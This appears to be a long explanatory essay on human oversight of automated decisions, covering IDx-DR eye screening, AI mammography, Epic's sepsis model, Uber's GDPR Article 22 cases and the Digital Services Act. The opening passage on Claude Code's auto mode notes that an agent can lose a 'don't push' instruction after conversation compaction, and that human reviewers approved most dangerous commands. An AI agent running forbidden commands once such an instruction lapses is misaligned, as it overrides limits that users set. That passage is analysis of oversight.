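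The automated check in Claude Code enforces an instruction such as "don't push" (don't send the code to the shared repository), but the instruction can disappear if the program shortens a long conversation to save space. A rule in the settings that forbids the command still applies after the conversation is shortened.

The second reading fits more of the evidence, especially the falling catch rate and the effect of stating the rules. But it doesn't require giving people more authority over individual commands. Both readings support using the automated check for routine steps.

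### When a person should still approve

Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. The documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". The March article conceded that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

Some of Anthropic's customers set similar limits. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and verifies each action by hand when a session involves production infrastructure. A platform engineering manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These accounts come from Anthropic's marketing, so they show what some customers do but aren't evidence that it works.

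Although testers caught few dangerous commands in the experiment, the advice to have people review the most dangerous ones makes sense if the reviewer sees only a few prompts, knows the system and expects trouble. Claude Code users can arrange this by writing an "ask" rule for particular commands and leaving the rest to auto mode. The user's answer then replaces the automated check for those commands, so approving them without reading the prompt leaves them with no review. A user whose only rule covers the command that updates the live website will probably read the prompt, but is likely to go back to clicking through after adding rules for fifty routine commands.

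## AI that screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor

The eye test IDx-DR serves clinics that have nobody qualified to read the pictures, whereas Claude Code's automated check replaced a person who was already at the keyboard. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised IDx-DR as the first device whose screening results don't need to be interpreted by a clinician. Its maker, IDx, is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells the test as LumineticsCore.

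The test looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina. The disease can lead to blindness, and treatment works best early, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. But an FDA official quoted in CLP Magazine in 2018 said that about half of patients don't see their eye doctor every year.

### What the test decides

A member of the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye. The software checks that the images are in focus and well exposed, and that they show the right parts of the retina. If they don't pass, the operator retakes them, if necessary after widening the patient's pupils with eye drops. Separate detectors then look for signs of the disease, such as bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another algorithm combines their findings into a single result within seconds.

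Patients whose images pass can get only two results. According to the American College of Physicians' *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), one is "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional". The other is negative, with an instruction to repeat the test in 12 months. "More than mild" is roughly the point at which American guidelines recommend seeing a specialist.

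The FDA also limited the test to adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and to photographs from one model of camera, according to its decision summary in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. The FDA excluded pregnant patients because retinopathy can progress very rapidly in pregnancy, Drug Discovery and Development reported.

Patients with a positive result see a specialist, so nobody has laser treatment based on the software's result alone. A false positive leads to an unnecessary appointment, where the specialist corrects the error. A false negative is more serious, because the patient goes home reassured and may not have another examination for a year.

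IDx-DR's narrow scope is also a drawback, because it doesn't screen for glaucoma, another cause of blindness that people with diabetes may be at higher risk of. In the trial that led to its authorisation, 11 participants had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and six of them got a negative result for retinopathy. The researchers estimated that about two of the six had some form of glaucoma. The negative results weren't wrong, but a patient could easily take "negative" to mean that their eyes were healthy. The FDA said patients would still need a complete eye examination at 40, at 60 and whenever they had symptoms.

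### A trial with thresholds fixed in advance

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR on 900 people at ten primary care practices in 2017. Abràmoff founded IDx, which paid for the trial. As a safeguard, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and kept the company away from the system and the results until the trial ended.

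The researchers also set their standards for success beforehand, after discussing them with the FDA. They aimed for a sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the test finds) of 85% and a specificity (the share of people without it whom the test clears) of 82.5%. To meet the formal requirement, the results only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or lower and a specificity of 77.5% or lower. Without standards set in advance, a developer can look at the results and then choose a cut-off or a definition of success that the product meets.

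Existing clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the cameras after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider images of the same patients' eyes and scans of retinal thickness. Three expert readers graded the photographs without seeing the software's answers.

The researchers had both an IDx-DR result and an expert grade for 819 participants. The software found 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The published sensitivity is 87.2%, and the published specificity is 90.7% after a correction for recruiting extra high-risk patients. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial ruled out 75%, but the true figure could be a little below 85%.

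The software was better at finding the most dangerous cases. It flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight. When the researchers also counted people whose thickness scans showed such disease, it flagged 47 of 51.

An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop to about 87% partly to tougher grading and partly to images taken by novices. A clinic that had relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the test to miss three in every 100 cases of the disease instead of about 13.

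### What the accuracy means for 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 people take the test, all of them get a result, and 10% have more than mild retinopathy.

| | Has the disease | Doesn't have it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Test refers the patient | 87 | 84 | 171 |
| Test is negative | 13 | 816 | 829 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The test misses 13 people and refers 84 needlessly, so about half of referrals are unnecessary. In the trial, the share was only 27% because 24% of the participants had the disease. As with card fraud, false alarms make up a larger share of flagged cases when the problem is rarer.

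The software would miss 13 of 100 cases, but many of these patients would otherwise have had no examination at all. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked into the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. Even at 73%, ophthalmologists would find only about 37 of the 100 cases if half the patients saw one, compared with 87 for the software.

This comparison favours the software for people who wouldn't otherwise have an eye exam. The case for the software is weaker for someone who sees a good specialist every year and stops because the family doctor's office now offers a quick test. A clinic could make such a patient worse off while improving its average results.

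Other evidence suggests that AI is at least competitive with human readers. *Clinical setting-dependent diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence* (Chen, Chan and Chan, 2026) pooled 28 studies. AI found 96.2% of cases that needed a referral, while people grading photographs remotely found 88.6%. But these figures come mostly from different studies with different patients and cameras, and Chen and colleagues caution that they don't prove AI is better.

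### When the images are too poor

IDx-DR refuses to give a result if the images remain poor after several attempts. In the trial it refused 33 of the 852 participants whom the experts had been able to grade, and ten of those 33 had the disease. If clinics had treated a refusal as an all-clear, the test would have found 173 of 208 cases, or 83%. If they had referred everyone it refused, they would have found 183, or 88%. The FDA's instructions require an immediate retest or a referral, so a refusal should never end the process. (The wider rules for passing uncertain cases to people come later.)

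Refusals can be far more common outside a trial. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) covers the system's use on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Only 63.4% got a result. Staff couldn't obtain images from 10.5%, and the software rejected the images of the other 26.1%. Small pupils and cataracts were common reasons, so older patients were more likely to go without a result.

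The German researchers didn't use eye drops or let staff retake images that the software rejected. In the American trial, 23.6% of participants needed drops, so a high refusal rate without them is not very surprising. The hospital's patients also included people with known eye disease, whom the American rules exclude.

When the software did give a result, it matched the doctor's grade in 54.2% of patients, overstated the severity in 41.0% and understated it in 4.8%. Hunfeld and colleagues reasonably see overstatement as the safer mistake, although it can waste specialists' time. Some of these mismatches were harmless, since the European version reports four grades and calling a healthy eye "mild" wouldn't necessarily lead to a referral.

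Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data*, studied 1,716 patients at the same hospital, over a period that overlaps with Hunfeld's. Among patients with usable images, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 90.2% and a specificity of 83.0%, close to the American trial's results. When the researchers counted everyone without a result as undetected, sensitivity fell to 52.7%.

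The lower figure applies if the hospital does nothing when a patient gets no result. If it instead sent those patients to an ophthalmologist, along with everyone who tested positive, 900 of the 1,716 patients would need an examination. That is still 48% fewer than examining everyone, and only two patients with severe disease would be missed.

Poschkamp and colleagues also tested a competing system, RetCAD, which warns about poor images but scores them anyway. At its standard setting, it missed 13 patients with severe disease. Lowering the referral threshold cut this to two, with 766 patients referred to an ophthalmologist, fewer than with IDx-DR. A test can therefore be safe without refusing poor images. However, the researchers chose the new threshold after seeing these patients' results, so it may do less well on other patients, and they caution that it might not suit another population.

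### Uptake, follow-up and newer systems

Few American clinics seem to use tests like this. Doctors billed for automated retinal screening in 3,440 of 154,136 records of diabetic eye imaging, or about 2%, according to Eyes On Eyecare (2025).

A referral also helps only if the patient goes to the appointment. In *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026) combined six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend a follow-up appointment when AI was part of the screening. They rate the certainty of this evidence as low, partly because some clinics also added reminders or phone calls.

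The largest difference came from ACCESS, a randomised trial of IDx-DR among young people with diabetes. Of the 25 whose AI result was abnormal, 64% went on to see an eye specialist, compared with 22% of the control group, who were only told to have an eye examination. This comparison overstates the AI's benefit, because people who have just been told that a test found a problem have a stronger reason to go than people due for a check-up.

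A trial in Rwanda isolated the effect of giving results faster. AI graded everyone's images, and the researchers randomly assigned patients with a positive result to hear immediately or to wait three to five days for a human grader. Of those who heard immediately, 51.5% attended follow-up, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. A person could also give an immediate result, but few clinics have a grader on site.

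Follow-up can matter more than another few points of accuracy. If 64% of the 87 people correctly referred in the worked example saw a specialist, 56 of the 100 with the disease would be seen. In an American study by Dow and colleagues, which combined IDx-DR with human graders, only 35.5% attended a follow-up appointment within 90 days. At that rate 31 would be seen, fewer than the 37 whom the ophthalmologists would have found if half of the patients had attended. Dow and colleagues counted only appointments at one university's eye institute, though, so the true rate may have been higher.

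FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists later clearances for autonomous tests from two more manufacturers, Eyenuk and AEYE Health. Eyes On Eyecare reports that Eyenuk's EyeArt had a pooled sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 81% across 17 studies. In the example of 1,000 patients, it would miss five cases and make 171 needless referrals. Whether this is better than 13 missed cases and 84 needless referrals depends largely on how many appointments the local specialists have free.

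*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports that AEYE Health has tested its system, AEYE-DS, in three trials with more than 1,200 patients. Several of the researchers work for the company. Digital Diagnostics has developed a version of its system for a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye and captures less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new trial of that version at eight primary care sites. Another trial makes sense because the original results came from a different camera and twice as many images.

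### Who pays for a missed case

A family doctor who relies on a specialist's reading can hold the specialist responsible for it. With IDx-DR, no specialist looks at the images, and the doctor may not be able to judge them. The developer has said it accepts liability for the system's performance. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, describes this as an exceptional contractual arrangement.

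The arrangement gives the company a financial reason to care about missed cases. It also removes the objection that doctors would be blamed for autonomous AI decisions they had no part in. But it probably covers less than patients might assume. A clinic that uses the wrong camera or ignores a refusal may itself be liable for the result. And a patient can't claim for a missed case until somebody discovers it, perhaps years later.

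### Mammography: fewer readings, but people still decide

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. A randomised trial of about 106,000 women compared this with a system in which AI first scored each mammogram for risk. Those with the highest scores went to two radiologists and the rest to one, who could also see the AI's findings. Earlier results from the trial showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

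Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram and people decided whom to recall, so the trial doesn't show how well the AI would do alone. The software did decide by itself how many radiologists would read each mammogram. If it gave a woman with cancer a low score, only one radiologist, instead of two, read her mammogram.

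Swedish women already had a screening service with two expert readers, and removing both would have risked making it worse. Many people with diabetes, by contrast, were getting no eye examination, so a test that misses 13% of cases could still be a large improvement. The case for letting AI screen alone therefore depends as much on the lack of existing examinations as on the software's accuracy.

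### Epic's sepsis model: testing elsewhere and watching for drift

In a 2021 study, a sepsis model from Epic, which sells electronic health record software to hospitals, missed two thirds of cases. The model alerted clinicians and did not make decisions, but the result is a reason to be cautious about accuracy figures from vendors.

The study, by Wong and colleagues, was an external validation, a test on patients from a place that didn't supply the model's training data. It used records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. One measure was how often the model gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. Guessing would score 50%. Wong and colleagues found 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported.

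A model can do worse in a new hospital because the patients are different, staff record information differently, or the hospital defines the disease in another way. The vendor's own test can't reveal these problems if it uses the same kind of data as the training.

IDx-DR was tested at ten ordinary clinics before it went on sale in the United States, whereas hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's model before anyone had evaluated it independently. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends similar testing for AI devices in general, at three or more geographically diverse American sites (Baser, 2026, *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*).

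Even a good external validation measures a system's accuracy only for the period in which it took place. Accuracy can change after deployment because the cases or the data have changed, which is called drift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes an example from a Michigan hospital, where the COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients. Epic's model began raising so many spurious alerts that the hospital switched it off in April 2020.

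The rules for retinal software cover changes to the software better than changes in the clinics that use it. The federal regulation in the eCFR, the online code of US regulations, requires the developer to define in advance what level of technical change could affect safety or effectiveness. Under IDx's plan, such a change requires a new submission to the FDA before the altered product goes on sale. But the device-specific requirements don't oblige anyone to keep measuring accuracy in clinics, where the staff and patients can change while the software stays the same.

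At the German hospital, IDx-DR rejected the images of 46.9% of patients on one medical student's first day with the camera. By the fourth day it rejected none. After a 196-day break, the rate rose to 18.8% because the student was out of practice.

A clinic can track its refusal rate and its share of positive results every week at almost no cost. A sudden rise in refusals would point to a dirty lens or a new operator. Neither number would reveal a gradual increase in missed cases, and waiting for complaints wouldn't help much. The FDA's database shows only one adverse-event report for this type of device, from 2025, which involved glaucoma. That isn't very reassuring, because missed cases often go unnoticed. To find out how many cases the software misses, a clinic has to send images from some of the patients who tested negative to an expert.

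## Uber's drivers and the law on solely automated decisions

Digital Diagnostics openly sells a test that gives results without a doctor. By contrast, when drivers for Uber's ride-hailing app challenged their dismissals in the Dutch courts, Uber argued that software hadn't made the decisions alone because its employees had checked the software's findings.

The argument mattered because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, restricts solely automated decisions that seriously affect someone. The restriction doesn't apply if a person plays a meaningful part in the decision, so courts have had to work out what counts as meaningful.

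### The Amsterdam judgment of 2023

Uber had sent four drivers messages saying that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's account of the case, describes the process that Uber set out in court. Software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, explains that one possible sign of fraud was a driver repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time.

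In principle, this was a stricter check than Cigna's, which covered denials in batches of 50. Uber welcomed a lower court's 2021 ruling as confirmation that its processes had "meaningful human involvement", according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that Uber had dismissed three of the four drivers by solely automated decision because the human review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber's own privacy notice described deactivation for fraud as automated decision-making. Its messages to the three drivers didn't mention any specific conduct, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted them or let them give their side. Uber also failed to explain how its employees had influenced the result. The court noted that the risk team worked in Kraków, Poland, but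 this seems the weakest point, since a careful reviewer could work anywhere.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, which the court thought made real human involvement plausible enough. An interview can give the reviewer information the software doesn't have, such as why a driver cancelled six rides in an hour.

The court looked for evidence that the risk team's employees had affected the outcome, and didn't measure how many wrong decisions they caught. A written protocol wasn't enough, so a company that expects to defend its human review needs records of what reviewers examined and what they changed.

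The three drivers also won the right to an explanation. Uber had to tell them which factors the system considered and how much weight each one had overall, in enough detail for them to understand the decision. Uber objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court replied that Uber could protect its secrets by giving partial information, but couldn't refuse to give any.

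Uber still didn't comply, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the union that supported the drivers. In October 2023 a judge found that Uber had told two drivers more about the human review, which the higher court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing about the automated part. The penalty of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000.

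But the court held that people have this right to an explanation only when a decision is solely automated. Metikoš (2023) argues in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the GDPR's wording also allows a broader reading, and notes that Austria's regulator ordered an explanation in 2020 for a decision that wasn't fully automated. Under the Dutch court's reading, a company that adds a reviewer with real influence avoids both Article 22 and the duty to explain, even if the decision rests mostly on the software's output.

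### The €825 million fine

A second dispute began in France, where 171 drivers complained through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), took over the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. In August 2026 the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022.

The AP found that Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. When the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists breaches of Article 22 and Article 13, the latter because Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions. The French regulator, CNIL, worked on the case with the AP, and its *Automated decisions*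 (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention". According to the AP, Uber has since stopped the violations.

Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed. No court had given a final ruling by 8 October 2026. Uber also disputes some of the facts, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that people reviewed every permanent deactivation for fraud, and that it never automated any permanent deactivations.

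The 2023 judgment weakens this defence, because Uber had also told that court that people reviewed its decisions to permanently deactivate drivers for fraud. But the judgment covered only a few drivers, and the AP's finding about permanent deactivations concerns low ratings rather than fraud, so new evidence could still decide the appeal.

Uber also says that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine works out to about €6.5 million for each of them, which sounds excessive, but the figure of 126 covers only one of about five years and excludes drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. The AP hasn't published a total. Even a brief suspension can matter a good deal to a driver who needs that week's fares to pay the rent.

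The size of the fine depends largely on the size of the company. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover, and Uber's was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the AP could have fined it up to €1.78 billion. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far has been annulled or is under challenge. It would be premature to treat Uber's fine as settled.

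### How Article 22 works

The first requirement is a decision about an individual. It can come from fixed rules or a learned model, because Article 22 doesn't depend on whether the software counts as AI.

The decision must also be based "solely" on automated processing. Under European regulators' 2018 guidelines, a decision still meets this condition if the human involvement is only a token gesture. For the review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. This is close to the definition of meaningful human involvement used so far, except that the guidelines don't set a minimum time for each case.

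Finally, the decision must have a legal effect or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Deactivating a driver did both, because it ended a contract and cut off income. A blocked card payment in an online shop usually does neither, so Article 22 probably doesn't cover most of what Stripe's Radar does. According to Biber, the Amsterdam appeal judgments also treated assigning rides and calculating prices as automated decisions. These are harder to classify, because one badly priced trip hardly affects a driver's income, but thousands of them determine it.

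If a decision meets all these conditions, Article 22 prohibits it unless one of three exceptions applies:

1. The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
2. EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards.
3. The person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

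These exceptions let software decide first, with a person reviewing the case if the customer asks. Without an exception, a person has to take part before the decision takes effect. A lender that shows it needs instant decisions to offer a loan contract could therefore refuse applicants automatically, as long as it had someone available to reconsider.

### When a score counts as the decision

Automated decisions often involve one company that calculates a score and another that acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained only the general method, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

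The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Here, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to the passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's final step counted as the decision, SCHUFA could deny having made one, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

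The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an employee copy a score into a form. It doesn't specify how strongly a lender must rely on the score for the article to apply, and the rate of agreement alone can't show how much the lender relied on it. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of 100 low-scoring applicants. Its staff may be following the score without thinking, or they may have read every file and found that the score was nearly always right. To tell which, a court would have to examine what the staff read and how long they spent, much as the Amsterdam court did with Uber's risk team.

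In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman in Austria whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to know which of her personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how, in terms she could understand.

The company might meet its obligation by telling her how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. Handing over a complex formula wouldn't be enough. If the company believes that an explanation would expose trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against hers. These requirements go further than Centrelink's debt notices, which gave recipients no way to see that the department had averaged their income.

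This kind of explanation helps people spot factual errors about themselves, but it is less useful for finding a systematic fault. A driver might learn that cancelled rides counted against him without learning that the app had recorded thousands of other drivers' cancellations wrongly.

### The UK's more permissive rules

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new articles allow most kinds of significant decision to be solely automated if the organisation provides safeguards.

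| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards |
| Sensitive data | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest | Similar restrictions remain |
| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to comment and a way to contest | The same, plus information about the decision |
| "Solely" automated | Defined by guidelines and courts | The law itself refers to "no meaningful human involvement" |

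When an organisation in the UK judges whether human involvement in a decision was meaningful, it must also consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's behaviour or characteristics. Ministers can make further rules about what counts as meaningful involvement. In its guidance on AI and data protection, written under the earlier law, the UK regulator expects reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation against other information and to have the authority to reject it.

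Under these rules, Uber could probably let software suspend a driver in London for suspected fraud without showing that the contract made an automated decision necessary. It would have to tell the driver about the decision, consider his response and have a person review the case if he asked. The driver would lose income in the meantime. California's law for health insurers, by contrast, requires a clinician to review any denial on medical grounds before it takes effect.

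UK and EU law differ less in practice than the words "prohibited" and "allowed" suggest, because an EU company that qualifies for the contract exception can also decide first and review later. The UK's change matters most to companies that couldn't meet any of the three exceptions. The quality of the later review becomes the main protection for people affected by those companies' decisions.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

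In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change in the same direction. The proposal would have turned Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It would also have made clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it.

The proposed text addresses a real uncertainty about when automated decisions are necessary. A person can make almost any decision that software makes, though more slowly, so on a strict reading automation is almost never necessary. PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the proposed text. That is probably true of necessity, but Uber would still have had to offer human intervention and inform its drivers properly.

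The Council, where member states' governments negotiate EU laws, removed the rewrite from its version of the text. The European Parliament and the Council must agree on a common text before the GDPR can change. Article 22 remains in force in the EU for now, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns the design of AI systems rather than individual decisions, which Article 22 of the GDPR covers. Developers must design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems used in hiring, managing workers and assessing people's credit.

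The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For AI that identifies people remotely, for example from camera footage, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

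Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision. A person on the loop could be enough if the system shows them what they need and they can intervene in time. Article 14 also doesn't specify what share of errors reviewers must catch. A developer could provide clear displays, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and reviewers could still fail to notice that the AI had become less reliable, as most physicians did in the heart-sound experiment.

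These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay doesn't affect Article 22, so a company that dismisses workers by software still has to follow the GDPR.

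The Act also fills part of the gap that Metikoš found in the Dutch judgment. When he wrote, the draft gave the people affected no right to an explanation. The final version gives them that right for many decisions based on high-risk systems, including those a person makes with a system's help.

### Ben Green's objection

All these laws assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that the evidence doesn't support this assumption. People often can't tell which recommendations are wrong, and they may override correct ones. Requiring oversight to be "meaningful" doesn't help much if nobody knows how to achieve that.

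In Anthropic's later experiment, the testers could read every dangerous command and had the authority to block it, yet they approved most of them. A reviewer may therefore have everything the usual legal test requires and still miss most errors.

Green's other concern is blame. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing out that an employee makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the employee looks responsible, while the officials who bought the system and the company that sold it face less scrutiny. Requiring human oversight can therefore make it easier for an agency to adopt an algorithm it shouldn't use.

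He proposes that institutions justify their use of an algorithm in advance. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency couldn't go ahead without democratic approval.

The FDA's authorisation of IDx-DR resembled the first part of this, because the company had to show beforehand that the test was accurate. A promise that a doctor would look at the results would not have been enough alone.

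Public review seems to be the more valuable half of Green's proposal. A department willing to keep Robodebt's income averaging from Cabinet might also write a misleading justification. But if the department had been required to publish its method, the welfare organisations that later explained the fault could have done so before the launch. Public review is harder to apply to companies, which don't answer to voters and have trade secrets to protect, so a regulator would have to do much of the reviewing.

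### The case for keeping a right to human review

Green's evidence mostly concerns people who check a stream of machine decisions. Under a right to human review, by contrast, the person affected usually picks out the case and can bring new information. A driver might, for example, send the reviewer a hospital letter explaining why he cancelled every ride one afternoon.

Reviewing decisions only on request also changes how many errors reviewers fix and introduce. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and 200 of them are wrong. As in the earlier example, reviewers catch 60% of wrong decisions and wrongly reverse 5% of correct ones. If they review everything, they fix 120 errors and introduce 490. If only 500 people ask for a review, 100 of whom received a wrong decision, the same reviewers fix 60 errors and introduce 20.

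| | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Errors remaining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Review of all 10,000 decisions | 120 | 490 | 570 |
| Review of 500 complaints | 60 | 20 | 160 |

Review on request helps here because 20% of the complaints concern real errors, compared with 2% of all decisions. If people complained at random, the reviewers would again do more harm than good. Review on request also misses 100 wrong decisions that nobody complained about, so the organisation still needs random audits to find them.

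The right has value beyond correcting errors. A German lawyer's guide, Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, connects Article 22 with human dignity and the idea that nobody should become "the mere object of a machine decision". People might reasonably want a human to hear them out before they lose their livelihood, even if the software is more accurate on average. This argument is stronger for a dismissal than for a refused phone contract, and it supports human review only if the reviewer listens.

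Uber's drivers used their legal rights to make the company describe a process they couldn't see, and a court then found that the human involvement in it was symbolic. If the law had only required Uber to justify its software to a regulator, the drivers might have had no way to bring the case themselves.

None of this helps people who don't know they can ask for a human review. Research the AP published in April 2026 found that nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention. Organisations could easily offer a review in the same message as the decision, as EU rules already require when an online platform removes a user's post.

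## The EU Digital Services Act: publishing reasons, appeals and error rates

When an online platform in the EU removes a user's post, the Digital Services Act requires it to explain why and to tell the user how to challenge the decision. The Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers decisions that are probably too minor for Article 22 of the GDPR, such as deleting a holiday photo. It doesn't restrict automated decisions the way Article 22 does, so software can remove the photo before anyone has looked at it.

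Platforms must also send a copy of each explanation, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. The eight largest social media platforms in the EU sent 630 million between July and December 2025, about 3.4 million a day, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). The database is probably the world's largest public record of automated decisions, although people made some of the decisions in it.

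### From a removed post to an outside ruling

Suppose a cookery teacher posts a video on sharpening knives, and a platform's software removes it as an advert for weapons. Under Article 17, the platform must send her a "statement of reasons" by the time the removal takes effect. In it, the platform must explain what it did, which facts it relied on, and whether it acted on a report or on its own initiative. It must also disclose whether it used software to find the video or decide to remove it, name the law or platform rule it believes the video broke, and explain how the video broke it.

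Platforms based 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 on their own rules, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

The teacher then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Software can remove her video without human review, but Article 20 requires the platform to decide her complaint under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, not by software alone. People who report a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so the system covers missed violations as well as wrong removals.

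The word "supervision" allows a review as weak as the one Cigna's doctors gave when they signed denials in batches. But reviewing each complaint properly seems feasible. Users appealed 165 million decisions in about two years. At one minute each, the reviews would take 2.75 million hours, or the work of about 800 people across all the platforms over that period.

Under Article 21, the teacher can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide. If she wins, the platform pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she doesn't have to pay the platform's costs unless she acted in bad faith. The body can't tie its members' pay to the outcome, whereas Medicare's WISeR pilot pays review companies a share of the savings. The main weakness is that the platform doesn't have to follow the ruling, though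 she can still go to court.

Few users take their disputes to these bodies, which reviewed just over 1,800 about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The platforms themselves reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. As with insurers, neither percentage is the error rate across all decisions, because users choose which ones to appeal. Still, the platforms changed almost 50 million decisions, and many of those mistakes would probably have gone unnoticed if users couldn't complain.

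### Error rates that measure different things

Article 15 requires platforms to publish how many complaints they received, the reasons for them, the median time to decide them and how many decisions they reversed. Platforms must also publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break down the accuracy figures by language.

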